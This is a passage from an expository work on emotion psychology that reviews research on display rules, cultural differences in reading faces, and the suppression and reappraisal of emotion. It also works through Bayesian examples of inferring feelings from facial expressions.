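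Fridlund's alternative, the behavioural ecology view, argues that displays evolved to influence other people and signal what someone intends or wants from them. A smile may invite friendship or play, and a scowl may warn of an attack. On this view, a polite smile does not cover a truer expression. People who smile alone may be imagining company, like the viewers who thought a friend was watching in another room.

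The dispute is hard to settle because Fridlund can attribute a solitary smile to an imagined audience, and Ekman's supporters can attribute a blank face to a display rule. Secret filming makes both explanations less plausible, since people who do not know about the camera have less reason to perform or hold back. *Spontaneous Facial Actions Map onto Emotional Experiences in a Non-social Context* (Namba, Kabir and colleagues, 2017) used secret recordings of Japanese film viewers and found that particular facial movements went with particular reported feelings. This supports some direct link between feelings and faces, though an imagined audience could still have played a part.

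The game results do not settle which theory is right either. Friends' smiles followed their joy, which counts against Fridlund's stronger claim that smiles are unrelated to felt emotion. But a friend who is winning also has more reason to share the moment or to gloat, so changing social motives could produce the same pattern.

Barrett and colleagues set this dispute aside, but they doubt that an emotion has one standard face that people then adjust. An angry person may scowl, smile or keep a straight face, depending on which helps in the situation. In *Context Reconsidered*, Barrett uses a photograph of a woman's face that changes meaning once the viewer learns that it shows Serena Williams, triumphant after beating her sister Venus at the 2008 US Open.

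For inverse appraisal, basic emotion theory justifies keeping the felt emotion e as the middle term of the formula. On that theory, Tom should ask what Nora would have shown without the pressure to be polite, and a glimpse of her face when she thinks she is alone is especially informative. If Barrett and colleagues are right, he still needs e, but a general list of expressions will not help him much, and he has to learn how Nora's own expressions vary with the people she is with and the situation.

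If Fridlund is right, Tom should reason from the smile to a social motive, using P(x | a, m) in place of P(x | e). Nora's smile would then be evidence that she wants Tom to feel appreciated, but little evidence of what she thinks of cookbooks. The smile should also help him predict how she will behave towards him. *A Case for Moving Beyond Verbal Labeling in Facial Expression Perception Research* notes that there is little evidence so far on whether expressions predict behaviour.

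The theories also lead to different expectations about the strangers in the game. If they were masking their feelings, a careful observer might find traces of what they felt. Gratch and colleagues describe one stranger who tightened and pressed her lips after a bad spin, then quickly smiled. If a winning stranger had nothing to signal to the other player, there may be no suppressed smile to find.

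## Do cultures teach people to show different things?

Ekman and Friesen introduced the idea of display rules, learned norms about showing emotion, in 1969. Ekman's supporters often use these rules to explain a missing or unexpected expression, so their theory needs good evidence that the rules exist.

Darwin argued that facial expressions are the same everywhere, while anthropologists such as Margaret Mead believed they differed from culture to culture. In *Are facial expressions universal or culturally specific?*, Ekman recalls wanting to explain how so many clever anthropologists had come to believe in cultural differences. He proposed that emotions produce the same expressions in everyone, but people learn to manage them in public, where outsiders usually see them.

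### The stress-film experiment

To test the idea, Ekman and Friesen filmed male university students in Tokyo and California. Ekman (1999) says in *Facial Expressions* that they chose Japan because of the popular notion that Japanese people are inscrutable. They hoped to show that this impression came from rules about masking negative feelings in front of an authority figure.

The students watched a neutral travel film and stressful films of surgery and accidents while a hidden camera recorded their faces. According to the psychologist David Matsumoto, the researchers scored the last three minutes of the neutral film and all three minutes of the final stressful film. They used a modified version of the Facial Affect Scoring Technique, a forerunner of the Facial Action Coding System. The coders did not know which film a student was watching.

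Japanese and American students who watched the films alone made almost the same facial movements at the same points. Later, a scientist in a white coat sat with each student during a stressful film. The Japanese students showed more positive and less negative emotion than the Americans, and Ekman concluded that they were covering their distress with smiles.

Ekman and Friesen (1969), in *Nonverbal Leakage and Clues to Deception*, give three reasons why people who hide a feeling usually pretend to have another instead of keeping their faces still. Other people notice a blank face. A strong feeling shows through a neutral expression more easily than through an opposite one. And many occasions require people to show a particular feeling, as when a nervous job applicant has to look confident.

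The experiment became the standard evidence for display rules, although Ekman had treated the cultural half of his theory as unfinished. In *Cross-Cultural Communication Through Nonverbal Behavior*, a January 1972 report to the US defence agency that funded much of his research, Ekman (1972) declared that he had settled the dispute over universal expressions. But he called the question of how cultures conceal those expressions "the major untapped problem".

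Almost thirty years later, Matsumoto and Kupperbusch (2001) noted in *Idiocentric and allocentric differences in emotional expression* that this was still the only study to compare adults' spontaneous expressions across cultures using the same emotional material for everyone. The earlier study had never appeared in a peer-reviewed journal.

### What happened in the room?

Fridlund, who once followed Ekman's theory (Fridlund, 2015, *The Behavioral Ecology View of Facial Displays, 25 Years Later*), has criticised the experiment since the 1990s. His main complaint is that most retellings describe two phases, one alone and one in company, when there were three. Ekman agrees that there were three, but the two sides disagree about what happened in them. Crivelli and Fridlund's *Inside-Out* bases its account on Friesen's unpublished doctoral dissertation.

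| Phase | Ekman's account | Crivelli and Fridlund's account |
|---|---|---|
| First | Students watch alone; no national difference | Students watch alone; no national difference |
| Second | A graduate student in a white coat interviews them; no national difference | They watch with an experimenter; no national difference |
| Third | They watch the stressful films with the interviewer present; the Japanese smile more | The interviewer questions them during a replay; the Japanese smile more |

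Ekman argued that the Japanese students smiled to mask disgust or fear in front of a person of higher status. Fridlund asked why they had not also masked their feelings during the interview. Ekman replied that the interview had not upset anyone much, so there was little to mask.

That reply works only if Ekman describes the phases of the experiment correctly. If Crivelli and Fridlund's description is the correct one, the students showed no national difference while watching the unpleasant films beside an experimenter, which is the opposite of what Ekman predicted. They differed only when someone was asking them questions, so the Japanese students may have been smiling at the interviewer out of politeness while paying only partial attention to the film.

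Crivelli and Fridlund also accuse Ekman of leaving out a phase for decades and admitting it only recently. He did leave it out of several accounts, including his later recollections. But his 1999 chapter already discusses all three phases, and gives the version of them that Crivelli and Fridlund dispute.

Some of Fridlund's other objections are weaker. He noted that a fifth of the students showed no facial activity. Ekman answered that the proportion was the same in both countries, so it cannot explain a difference between them. Matsumoto and Kupperbusch add that the study had no control group who watched the films a second time alone. Boredom with a repeated film might change anyone's expressions, but it would explain the result only if Japanese students got bored differently.

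### Did the students feel the same things?

The hardest objection concerns what the students felt. A display rule alters the step from feeling to face, so the experiment needed Japanese and American students who felt the same and showed it differently. Ekman says that he collected the students' own reports of their feelings but never analysed them, because a student who masks his distress in front of a scientist may also play it down on that scientist's questionnaire. (Matsumoto and Kupperbusch say that the study did not assess feelings at all.)

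Ekman relied instead on earlier work by the psychologist Richard Lazarus, who had found the same physiological response to these films in Japanese and American viewers. This evidence is weaker than Ekman suggests, because similar bodily arousal can accompany different emotions, and Lazarus's results could not show what the students felt once the scientist had joined them.

Crivelli and Fridlund argue that the Japanese and American students probably did feel different things. They may have had different attitudes to authority, taking part in an experiment and watching a film with somebody else.

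This matters a great deal for inverse appraisal. In the basic formula, culture can change P(e | b, d, o), the feeling that an event produces, or P(x | e), the display that a feeling produces. Suppose one student smiles because he is pleased to have the scientist's company, and another smiles to hide his disgust at the surgery. The experiment could not distinguish these two smiles, but the first accurately reflects what the student thinks of the company, while the second would mislead anyone who took it as a sign of enjoyment.

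Ekman accepts that cultures differ in what provokes an emotion. His example is foods that people prize in one culture and find repulsive in another. But he thinks the underlying themes, such as disgust at eating something repulsive, are universal.

The historian Ruth Leys noticed another difficulty. In 1997 Ekman wrote that some people may follow display rules even when they are alone, either from habit or because they imagine how others would react. This would explain solitary smiles, but it means the experiment can no longer assume that people's faces are free of cultural rules when they are alone. Crivelli and Fridlund conclude that display rules have lost their only experimental support.

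That goes too far, because a difference that appears only in company still needs explaining, even if the solitary faces were not entirely natural. But the change makes private reactions a weaker check on public ones. If Ada keeps up her good manners when Priya is in the kitchen, her face when she is alone will not show whether she likes the stew.

Display rules could also be used to explain any result. In an early study of photographs, people in small-scale societies matched faces to the expected emotions less often than Ekman and his colleagues had predicted, and the researchers attributed this to display rules. Crivelli and Fridlund object that the researchers had no evidence for this and never considered that display rules might also account for high scores. James Russell, a leading critic of the photograph studies, conceded that expressions are more than 0% and less than 100% universal.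 Researchers do not help to narrow that range by bringing in display rules only after a prediction has failed.

### A second attempt

Matsumoto and Kupperbusch tried to improve on the experiment by measuring feelings as well as facial expressions. They used a questionnaire to ask European American women how willing they were to share with, lend to and make sacrifices for family, friends, neighbours and strangers. They then split the women at the median score into a more collectivist group, who tended to put the needs of a group first, and a more individualist group, who tended to put their own needs first.

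Each woman watched pleasant films, including one of a puppy playing with a flower, and unpleasant ones, including an amputation. The researchers attached electrodes that recorded nothing, so that she would think they were studying her body and forget about her face. She watched all the films alone, then again either alone or with "the professor in charge of the research" sitting opposite her beside the television. She rated her feelings after each set of films.

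The researchers had usable recordings of 40 women, ten in each combination of group and condition. They extracted the 15 seconds that began with the amputation or the puppy's first appearance, and 183 students rated the emotions they saw in these clips on a scale from 1 to 9. The table gives the average ratings for the amputation at the first and second viewings.

| Women | Second viewing | Happiness shown | Disgust shown | Sadness shown |
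|---|---|---|---|---|
| More collectivist | With the professor | 2.11, then 3.66 | 3.27, then 2.33 | 4.42, then 2.67 |
| More collectivist | Alone | 2.46, then 1.51 | 2.75, then 3.58 | 3.15, then 3.93 |
| More individualist | With the professor | 1.55, then 1.74 | 3.17, then 2.80 | 3.61, then 3.54 |
| More individualist | Alone | 2.05, then 1.31 | 3.44, then 3.84 | 3.62, then 3.54 |

When the professor was there, the collectivist women looked happier, less disgusted and less sad while watching an amputation. The individualist women's expressions changed much less. But the two groups reported the same feelings, and the professor's presence did not reliably change those reports. Among the ten collectivist women who watched the unpleasant films with the professor, those who said they felt happier looked less happy, with a correlation of −.81. For those who watched alone, the correlation was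 +.59.

These results answer two of the objections to the original study. The professor asked no questions during the films, so masking does not seem to require an interview. The women's reports of their feelings also did not become more polite when their faces did, as they might have if display rules governed both. But the women gave all their reports to an experimenter, and politeness may have affected all of them equally.

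The results for the pleasant films are harder to explain. With the professor present, the collectivist women looked slightly less happy and rather sadder while watching the puppy. Ekman and Friesen explained masking as a way to keep relations with the experimenter harmonious, but looking sadder at a puppy doesn't serve that purpose. Matsumoto and Kupperbusch acknowledge the problem and leave it to future research.

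Ten women is also a small group. The collectivist women who watched alone both times went from 1.72 to 3.10 on happiness at the puppy, although their situation had not changed. The study suggests that people who put their group first manage their faces more in company, but it cannot show that a national culture taught them to, because all the women were European Americans.

### What people say the rules are

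Most research on display rules since then has asked people about the rules instead of filming them. In Matsumoto (1990), *Cultural Similarities and Differences in Display Rules*, 42 American and 45 Japanese students looked at photographs of six emotions and rated how appropriate showing each one would be in eight situations, including alone, with close friends, with family, in public and with people of higher or lower status.

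Matsumoto expected the Japanese students to favour restraint only in some situations. He predicted that people in collectivist cultures would avoid showing negative emotions to their in-group, the people they count as their own, because harmony within it matters so much, but would be freer to show them to outsiders. He also expected that in cultures with strong hierarchies, people would show more positive emotion to their superiors and more negative emotion to those below them.

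His findings mostly supported the theory. Maricopa Community Colleges' *Cultural Display Rules*, a textbook account, says that Americans found negative emotions more acceptable in close relationships, while Japanese students found them more appropriate with outsiders or people of lower status. So someone who had learned from the film experiment that Japanese people hide displeasure would be wrong to assume that a Japanese manager who looks calm in front of a junior colleague is hiding displeasure. In the longer formula, P(x | e, a, c, m, k), the effect of the audience depends on the culture.

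Matsumoto and his colleagues later developed the Display Rule Assessment Inventory, a questionnaire that asks what people should do when they feel an emotion towards a particular person. It offers six main responses. If Nora were disappointed with Tom's cookbook, she could:

- express her disappointment just as she feels it;
- deamplify it, showing less than she feels;
- amplify it, showing more than she feels;
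- neutralise it, showing nothing;
- qualify it, showing her disappointment but adding a smile to soften it;
- mask it, showing only a smile.

If Nora amplifies or deamplifies her disappointment, Tom will misjudge its strength but can still tell that she is disappointed. If she neutralises it, he learns almost nothing from her face and, unless he realises this, may think she doesn't care either way. If she masks it, he will probably conclude that she likes the book. A survey that only asked how expressive people are would miss the differences between these responses.

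Matsumoto, Yoo and colleagues (2008), in *Mapping expressive differences around the world*, gave the inventory to more than 5,000 people in 32 countries. Everywhere, people endorsed showing more emotion to their in-group than to outsiders and believed in regulating their expressions to some degree. Individualist and collectivist cultures differed in how much expression they endorsed overall and in which emotions they thought suitable for each audience.

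Individualism explains only part of the difference in display rules between countries. In a comparison of the United States, Japan, South Korea and Russia, countries still differed after researchers accounted for how individualist or collectivist each person was. Display rules can also vary within a country, as they do between ethnic groups in the United States.

Countries may also differ less than their averages suggest. In international surveys of how people experience and express emotion, the vast majority of the variation in answers is between people in the same country rather than between countries.

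### From rules to behaviour

Questionnaire answers may describe how respondents think people should behave, how they would like to behave themselves or how they believe they behave. Crivelli and Fridlund argue that the meaning of "display rule" has changed without acknowledgement. Ekman originally meant a process that intervenes between an emotion and the face, but researchers now often use the term for people's opinions about which behaviour their culture permits. Surveys can show that these opinions differ, but not that people's facial expressions differ.

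In *Variation Among European Americans in Emotional Facial Expression*, Jeanne Tsai and Yulia Chentsova-Dutton looked for such differences between Americans of Scandinavian and Irish descent. Ethnographers have described Scandinavian cultures as valuing emotional restraint and Irish culture as valuing expression. The researchers used hidden cameras to film 14 students of Scandinavian descent and 11 of Irish descent, all at colleges in Minnesota, while the students relived strong emotional memories. The students' parents and grandparents had all been born in the United States, and the two groups were equally attached to mainstream American culture.

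Students of Irish descent were more likely than students of Scandinavian descent to smile while reliving happiness and love, with odds 4.4 times as high. The groups reported equally strong emotions, and the electrical conductance of their skin did not differ either. We would expect this pattern if the groups felt similar emotions but followed different display rules.

The evidence is weak, however. The researchers used a one-sided test because they had predicted the direction of the difference. With the more usual two-sided test, the probability of finding a difference this large by chance would be about 9%, above the conventional 5% limit. There were no significant differences for pride, anger or disgust, though the samples could have been too small to detect some.

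The groups also recalled different kinds of happy events. Half of the Scandinavian group remembered a new experience, such as being given a truck, while most of the Irish group remembered a success, such as getting the lead in a play. The difference in smiling remained after the researchers left out everyone who had recalled a new experience.

If the difference is real, a migrant family can keep its habits of expression after losing its accent and its language. Tsai and Chentsova-Dutton suggest that families or local institutions may pass these habits on, but the study did not test how. Inherited temperament is another possibility, since relatives share genes. Crivelli and Fridlund note more generally that nobody can trace exactly how much of a person's facial behaviour comes from biology and how much from culture.

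Studies of babies avoid some of this difficulty because babies have had less time to learn. In a 1992 study by Linda Camras and colleagues, Japanese and American infants made the same expressions when an adult held their arms still, but the Americans reacted sooner. The shared expressions support Ekman's view that cultures modify a common starting point. The difference in timing could come from early experience or be innate.

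Tsai and Chentsova-Dutton also note that descriptions of restrained cultures suggest people should hold back both positive and negative emotions. But researchers who observe people's behaviour tend to find larger differences between cultures in displays of positive emotions than negative ones.

Cowen and colleagues' home recordings from Japan and the United States are little help here, because participants were told to be expressive, which may have overridden any rule about showing restraint.

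### What a nationality tells you about one person

Priya may hear that people from Leon's country are reserved and wonder how much allowance to make for him. Suppose the two countries are the same size, 60% of people from his country and 40% of people from hers are reserved, and everyone else is expressive. Nationality would then account for only 4% of the variation in who is reserved, even though surveys would show a clear national difference.

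Leon has now eaten the stew five times without smiling. If the smile rates are the same as before and Priya started with even odds that he likes it, she should now put the chance at 19%, or at 12% if he came from her country. If she knew that he was reserved, her estimate should be 34%, and if she knew that he was expressive, 0.05%.

Knowing Leon's nationality is therefore better than assuming that his face shows what he feels, but much less useful than knowing Leon himself. It can also mislead Priya if she treats the average as true of everyone. If she assumes that all his compatriots are reserved, and an expressive one reacts to the stew with a blank face five times, she will put the chance that he likes it at 34%, when he almost certainly hates it.

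## Do readers allow for other people's display habits?

Priya could make some allowance for Leon because she had heard that his compatriots are reserved. Most readers don't have that kind of information and rely on what they learned at home. In 1989 Matsumoto and Ekman proposed that cultures teach display rules and also decoding rules, which are habits of interpreting other people's expressions.

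Suppose Hana grew up among people who show about half of what they feel, and Tom grew up among people who show one and a half times what they feel. They both see a stranger whose smile is a 4 on a scale of 10. Hana doubles it and concludes that the stranger's happiness is 8, while Tom divides it by 1.5 and gets about 2.7. Each would be right if the stranger came from their own group and badly wrong if the stranger came from the other's.

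### What people show and what they feel

Several studies had found that Americans rate photographed expressions as more intense than Japanese observers do, but it wasn't clear whether the observers were rating the face or the feeling behind it. Matsumoto, Kasri and Kooken (1999), in *American-Japanese Cultural Differences in Judgements of Expression Intensity and Subjective Experience*, therefore asked about the two separately. They showed 56 posed faces to 128 American and 80 Japanese students, who named the emotion in each face, rated the strength of the expression from 1 to 8, and then rated how strongly they thought the person was feeling it.

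Half of the people in the photographs were Japanese and half were white. Matsumoto and Ekman chose the pictures from about 5,000 so that every example of an emotion used the same facial muscles at the same strength.

The researchers grouped the faces by emotion and by the sex and race of the person shown, which gave 28 comparisons. The Americans rated the expression as stronger than the feeling in all 28, for Japanese and white faces alike, as we would expect if they were applying a habit from their own culture to everyone. The Japanese students' two ratings differed reliably in only nine comparisons, five in one direction and four in the other.

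This surprised the researchers, who had expected the Japanese students to adjust instead, by inferring stronger feelings than a face showed. They suggest that Americans learn to discount expressions because they know that other Americans exaggerate. They also suggest that Americans prefer not to see strong feelings in others, because they might then have to do something about them.

Matsumoto and colleagues also report that the Japanese students inferred stronger feelings than the Americans did in 19 of the 28 comparisons, but the way they adjusted the ratings makes this result less informative. The Americans gave higher ratings overall, which might only reflect how people in the two countries use rating scales, so the researchers rescaled each country's ratings around its own average. After this adjustment, a country that is above the other on expressions will almost inevitably be below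 it on feelings. The comparison within each country is more reliable. The Americans thought people felt less than they showed, while the Japanese students thought the two were about equal.

Asking for both ratings at once might have encouraged people to make them different, so the researchers had another 50 American students go through the photographs three times, making one judgement each time. These students also rated most expressions as stronger than the feelings behind them, but not the happy ones. For photographs of smiling Japanese women, for example, both ratings averaged 6.18. An American who judges this way might doubt that a man is as angry as he looks, yet assume that Nora is as happy as she looks.

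### Weak faces and strong ones

All of these faces showed emotions at high intensity, which is unusual in daily life. Matsumoto, Consolacion and colleagues (2002) tested other intensities in *American-Japanese cultural differences in judgements of emotional expressions of different intensities*. They used software to blend each person's neutral face with their emotional one, making a weak version halfway between the two and a very strong version 25% beyond the original. They showed the faces to 138 American and 137 Japanese students.

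This time the Japanese students did infer more feeling than the face showed, but only when the expression was weak. Of those who saw weak faces, 61% thought that the person felt more than they showed, and 27% thought the reverse. The Americans made no reliable distinction between felt and shown emotion for weak faces, but again judged that people with strong expressions felt less than they showed. Japanese participants explained in interviews that a large, uninhibited expression must have been justified by the situation. Americans said that everyone knows people exaggerate.

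These explanations assume that observers had display rules in mind, but neither study measured them. Matsumoto, Choi and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Culture, Display Rules, and Emotion Judgments* (2018) with 151 American and 78 Japanese students, who also filled in the Display Rule Assessment Inventory. The table gives the average ratings, on a scale from 0 to 8, by students who recognised the intended emotion.

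| Strength of the face | Americans: shown | Americans: felt | Japanese: shown | Japanese: felt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 4.32 | 4.46 | 3.18 | 3.54 |
| Strong | 6.02 | 5.87 | 5.38 | 4.81 |
| Very strong | 6.49 | 6.24 | 6.13 | 5.28 |

The Japanese students again inferred more feeling than they saw in weak faces, and this time in neutral ones too. But they also inferred less feeling than they saw in strong faces, and made a larger reduction than the Americans did, which contradicts both earlier studies. The researchers had no explanation for this. Perhaps the Japanese students thought faces follow feelings only loosely. Someone who believes that should guess that the feeling is closer to average than the face suggests, whether the expression is faint or vivid.

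The table also shows that before any rescaling, the Japanese students attributed weaker feelings than the Americans did at every strength. The claim that Japanese observers infer more feeling can therefore only mean more relative to what they see in the face.

The researchers tested whether display rules explained the national difference by adjusting for each student's answers to the inventory. The difference shrank by 69%, and adjusting for attitudes to groups, status and the self as well removed another 14%. This was the first direct evidence that people's rules for their own facial expressions are connected with how they read other people's.

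The 69% is rough, however, because the degrees of freedom reported for the two calculations imply that one included about 160 people and the other about 210. The method can also produce high percentages from weak evidence. In the 2002 study, it attributed between 84% and 93% of the gaps between the two ratings to attitudes toward groups and status, yet those attitudes explained only about 4% of the variation in the gap from one student to another.

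The students' descriptions of their rules raise another doubt. The Japanese students said that people should control their expressions more than the Americans thought they should, but the two groups reported controlling their own to the same degree. The Japanese students also scored lower on collectivism than the Americans. All three studies used psychology students and posed photographs, and none gave the students a reason for the emotion shown. Tom knows that Nora has just opened a present, so he may reason differently about her smile.

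### Do people read their own group better?

If readers interpret displays by the habits of their own culture, they should be most accurate with people who share those habits. Elfenbein and Ambady (2002) pooled 97 studies in *On the universality and cultural specificity of emotion recognition* and found such an in-group advantage. People everywhere recognised emotions better than chance, but they were on average 9.3 percentage points more accurate when the person expressing the emotion belonged to their own national, ethnic or regional group.

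The advantage was smaller between groups that had more contact with each other, as measured by living in the same country, physical proximity and telephone traffic. This suggests that people can learn an unfamiliar group's habits. Members of majorities were also worse at reading minorities than minorities were at reading them, probably because minorities get more practice by meeting members of the majority all the time.

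Matsumoto (2002) objected in *Methodological Requirements to Test a Possible In-Group Advantage in Judging Emotions* that most of these studies could not test for an in-group advantage. Suppose Americans read American faces better than Japanese observers do. The Americans might be better at reading their own people, or they might do better on this kind of test whoever is in the picture. Distinguishing these explanations requires a balanced study, in which both groups judge both sets of faces, but only 21 of the 97 studies were balanced. When Matsumoto recalculated the average from the balanced studies alone, the advantage fell to 3 points, and the margin of error included zero.

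In his own photographs, American observers recognised anger more often than Japanese observers did, both on white faces (89% against 75%) and on Japanese faces (85% against 61%). The Americans' higher score on white faces is therefore not good evidence of an in-group advantage.

His second requirement is more contentious. He argued that the expressions must be physically identical across the groups shown, with the same muscles moving to the same degree, because otherwise observers may be responding to differences in how clear the pictures are. Elfenbein and Ambady replied that his reanalysis contained an error and that correcting it restored the advantage. They also argued that subtle differences in how cultures express emotions are part of what they were studying. They compare these differences to dialects. Making all the faces identical is then like testing whether people understand their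 own dialect best by having everyone speak the standard language.

Matsumoto had anticipated this in a footnote, arguing that researchers would first have to show that people in different cultures move their faces differently in spontaneous situations, which nobody had done properly.

The two sides disagree partly about how to define the advantage. Matsumoto's matched faces are the right test of whether observers process the same expression differently when it comes from their own group. But someone trying to read a foreign colleague has to work with the expressions the colleague actually makes, so a difference in expression is as much of an obstacle as a difference in interpretation.

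Matsumoto accepted that people might read their own group's expressions better when those expressions are moderately clear, since everyone can read the clearest ones and nobody can read the most obscure. He noted that five of the six studies with the strongest evidence for this advantage used voices. *Cross-Cultural Emotion Recognition and In-Group Advantage in Vocal Expression* (Laukka and Elfenbein, 2020) pooled 37 studies of voices, with speakers from 26 cultural groups and listeners from 44. Listeners recognised many emotions in speakers from other cultures, but were more accurate with speakers from their own.

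As with the photographs of Grace, a high score in these studies shows that someone knows the local conventions for expressing anger or joy. It doesn't show that they can tell when a person is following those conventions without feeling the emotion.

### Eyes and mouths

Readers from different cultures may also look for emotion in different parts of the face. The muscles around the eyes are harder to control than those around the mouth. Yuki, Maddux and Masuda (2007), in *Are the windows to the soul the same*, reasoned that people who expect others to restrain their emotions should therefore trust the eyes, while people who expect open expression should look at the mouth, which is more expressive. Emoticons fit this idea. The Japanese happy face (^_^) has smiling eyes and a flat mouth, while the American :) has a smiling mouth.

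In the first experiment, 118 American and 95 Japanese students rated drawn faces whose eyes and mouths showed different emotions (happy, neutral or sad), on a scale from 1 (extremely sad) to 9 (extremely happy). When the eyes were happier than the mouth, the Japanese students' ratings averaged 5.81 and the Americans' 2.99. When the mouth was happier, the Japanese students' ratings averaged 4.78 and the Americans' 5.54.

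The Americans may have been unfamiliar with that way of drawing happy eyes. In a second experiment, the researchers combined eyes and mouths from different photographs of the same person, and new groups of students rated the resulting faces. The difference between the countries remained but was much smaller. Faces with happier eyes averaged 4.65 in Japan and 4.33 in the United States, while those with happier mouths averaged 4.85 in Japan and 5.48 in the United States. Even the Japanese students rated the faces with happier mouths slightly higher. The combined faces also looked odd, and happy eyes above a neutral mouth looked something like a scowl.

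In *Cultural Differences in Emoticon Perception*, Yamamoto, Kawahara and colleagues (2020) repeated the first experiment with 50 Japanese and 42 Dutch students. The Japanese students again gave more weight to the eyes. But the two groups did not differ reliably on either emoticon with a happy mouth, so the evidence that Westerners rely on the mouth was weaker.

Face masks and sunglasses allow a more natural test, because they hide one part of a real face and leave the rest unchanged. The results conflict. In *COVID-19*, a conference poster, Nayani, Yuki and colleagues (2022) report that sunglasses reduced Japanese participants' accuracy and confidence more than Americans'. Masks made the Americans less confident but no less accurate. In *Cultural Differences in the Effect of Mask Use*, white participants looked at the eyes more than Asian participants did, and masks impaired white participants'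 reading of expressions less. In that study, an individual's habit of looking at the eyes predicted how well they coped with masks, regardless of group.

Paying more attention to the eyes would help a reader spot a masked emotion only if the eyes reveal it. Yuki and colleagues suggest that Japanese people may be better at noticing false smiles, but they did not test this.

### Judging character from a smile

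Readers also judge people's traits from their smiles. For *Be Careful Where You Smile* (2016), Kuba Krys and colleagues asked more than 5,000 people in 44 cultures to judge smiling and unsmiling faces. People in many cultures rated smilers as more intelligent, but those in some, including Japan and Russia, rated them as less so. Smiling lowered ratings of intelligence more in societies that put less effort into making life predictable. One explanation is that a cheerful face looks naive where the future is uncertain.

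Smiling also did less to make people seem honest in countries with more corruption. If cheats smile as often as honest people, a smile doesn't help tell them apart.

Jeanne Tsai has studied what she calls ideal affect, the feelings that people would like to have. European Americans tend to value excitement more than East Asians do, and calm less. In a 2017 study by BoKyung Park, Tsai and colleagues, participants divided money between themselves and strangers whose faces they saw. European Americans trusted excited-looking strangers more and gave them more money, while Koreans favoured calm-looking ones, whatever the stranger's race or sex. The researchers suggest that people see an expression that matches their ideal as a sign of shared values.

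The same preference may affect who gets a job. Lucy Bencharit, Tsai and colleagues (2019) found that European Americans wanted to convey more excitement in job applications than Hong Kong Chinese people did, and smiled more intensely in video introductions. European Americans were also more likely to choose an excited applicant for a hypothetical internship. So an applicant from Hong Kong who badly wants a job, and shows it by being calm and composed, could seem not very interested to an American interviewer.

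## What changes inside when an emotion is suppressed?

An applicant who looks calm in a job interview may be calm, or she may be hiding her nerves. The psychologist James Gross distinguishes these cases by when a person intervenes in the course of an emotion. In his process model, Gross (2002), in *Emotion regulation*, lists five points at which people can do this. The applicant could use:

- situation selection, by applying only for jobs that don't require an interview;
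- situation modification, by asking to talk over the phone;
- attentional deployment, by concentrating on her notes instead of the interviewer's frown;
- cognitive change, by treating the interview as a chance to learn about the company;
- response modulation, by keeping her voice steady once she is already nervous.

Most of the research compares two strategies, reappraisal and expressive suppression. Reappraisal is a form of cognitive change, in which people think about an event differently so that it affects them differently. Expressive suppression is a form of response modulation. Gross and John (2003) give the example of keeping a poker face while holding a great hand.

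In the formula for inverse appraisal, reappraisal changes the felt emotion e, while suppression changes only the display x. The applicant's calm face is accurate evidence of how she feels if she has talked herself out of her nerves, but misleading if she is suppressing them.

A job candidate who calms down by thinking differently about the interview may look as calm as she feels and still want the job as much as ever. An interviewer can misread her calm as a lack of interest. Situation selection (choosing which situations to enter or avoid) can remove the evidence entirely. If Leon stays at home on stew nights because he dreads having to be polite about the stew, Priya sees only his reactions to other dishes.

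People do not always know that they are regulating an emotion. Gross gives the example of someone who exaggerates their joy at an unattractive present without being aware of it.

### Hiding disgust

In *Emotional Suppression*, Gross and Levenson (1993) showed 43 men and 42 women a short, disgusting film. They asked some participants just to watch, and others to behave so that an observer would not know they were feeling anything. The suppressors showed less emotion but reported feeling as much as the others. They also moved less and their hearts beat more slowly, but other measures suggested more activity in the sympathetic nervous system, which prepares the body for action.

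Gross (1998), in *Antecedent- and Response-Focused Emotion Regulation*, added reappraisal to the comparison. He showed 120 students a 64-second close-up film of an arm amputation. Forty watched without further instructions, 40 tried to think about the technical side of the operation so that they would feel nothing (reappraisal), and 40 tried not to let any feelings show (suppression). A camera behind darkened glass filmed them, and four coders who did not know which instructions each student had received rated the recordings. The table gives the average change from before the film.

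| Measure | Watched | Reappraised | Suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible disgust | 2.30 | 0.82 | 0.35 |
| Visible emotion overall | 2.27 | 1.03 | 0.45 |
| Skin conductance (rises with sympathetic activity) | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0.79 |
| Finger pulse amplitude (falls with sympathetic activity) | −3.25 | −2.70 | −6.08 |

The suppressors looked at least as calm as the reappraisers, but only the reappraisers reported less disgust than the watchers. Three watchers, four suppressors and no reappraisers had asked to stop the film, and Gross replaced those who asked with other students.

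Many of the reappraisers were probably hiding some emotion too, so their calm may not have been entirely genuine. When asked whether they had felt emotions and tried to hide them, the suppressors agreed far more than the watchers did, but only slightly more than the reappraisers.

The instructions had also told the reappraisers to feel nothing, so they may have reported what they thought the researcher wanted. Gross answers this objection with an experiment in which people reducing their emotions startled less at a loud noise, a reaction that is harder to fake than a questionnaire answer. But *Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions* (Zaehringer, Jennen-Steinmetz and colleagues, 2020) classifies that experiment as one in which participants chose their own strategy. The experiment therefore shows that people can change how they feel, but not that they did so by reappraisal.

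### Hiding amusement

Suppression affects pleasant feelings differently from unpleasant ones. In *Hiding feelings* (1997), Gross and Levenson showed sad, neutral and amusing films to 180 women, half of whom tried to hide their reactions. Those women reported less amusement than the others, both at the amusing film and at the sad one, which other viewers had found slightly funny in places. Suppressing sadness did not make people feel less sad, and in other experiments suppressing disgust or embarrassment did not change those feelings either.

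*Differences in the effect of adolescents' strategies for expressing academic emotions* found the same asymmetry in adolescents' feelings about schoolwork. One possible explanation is that people have more practice controlling negative emotions, but Gross considers the reason unclear.

The asymmetry matters to someone like Priya. If Leon hides his dislike of the stew, he still dislikes it just as much, but hiding his pleasure may reduce it. He could then honestly tell her that the stew was only fairly good, when he would have enjoyed it more had he let himself smile. The basic formula allows feelings to affect displays, but not the reverse.

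### Does hidden distress fade a little?

Later research has mostly confirmed that suppression changes facial expressions far more than feelings. In *Dealing with feeling*, Webb, Miles and Sheeran (2012) pooled 306 experimental comparisons of regulation strategies and concluded that suppressing emotional expression was effective, by 0.32 standard deviations on average. But that average combines feelings, behaviour and bodily responses. A table in the textbook chapter *Emotion Regulation* lists these effects separately for response modulation, a broader category that also includes attempts to suppress feelings and thoughts. Response modulation had an effect of 0.90 on behaviour and no reliable effect on reported feelings.

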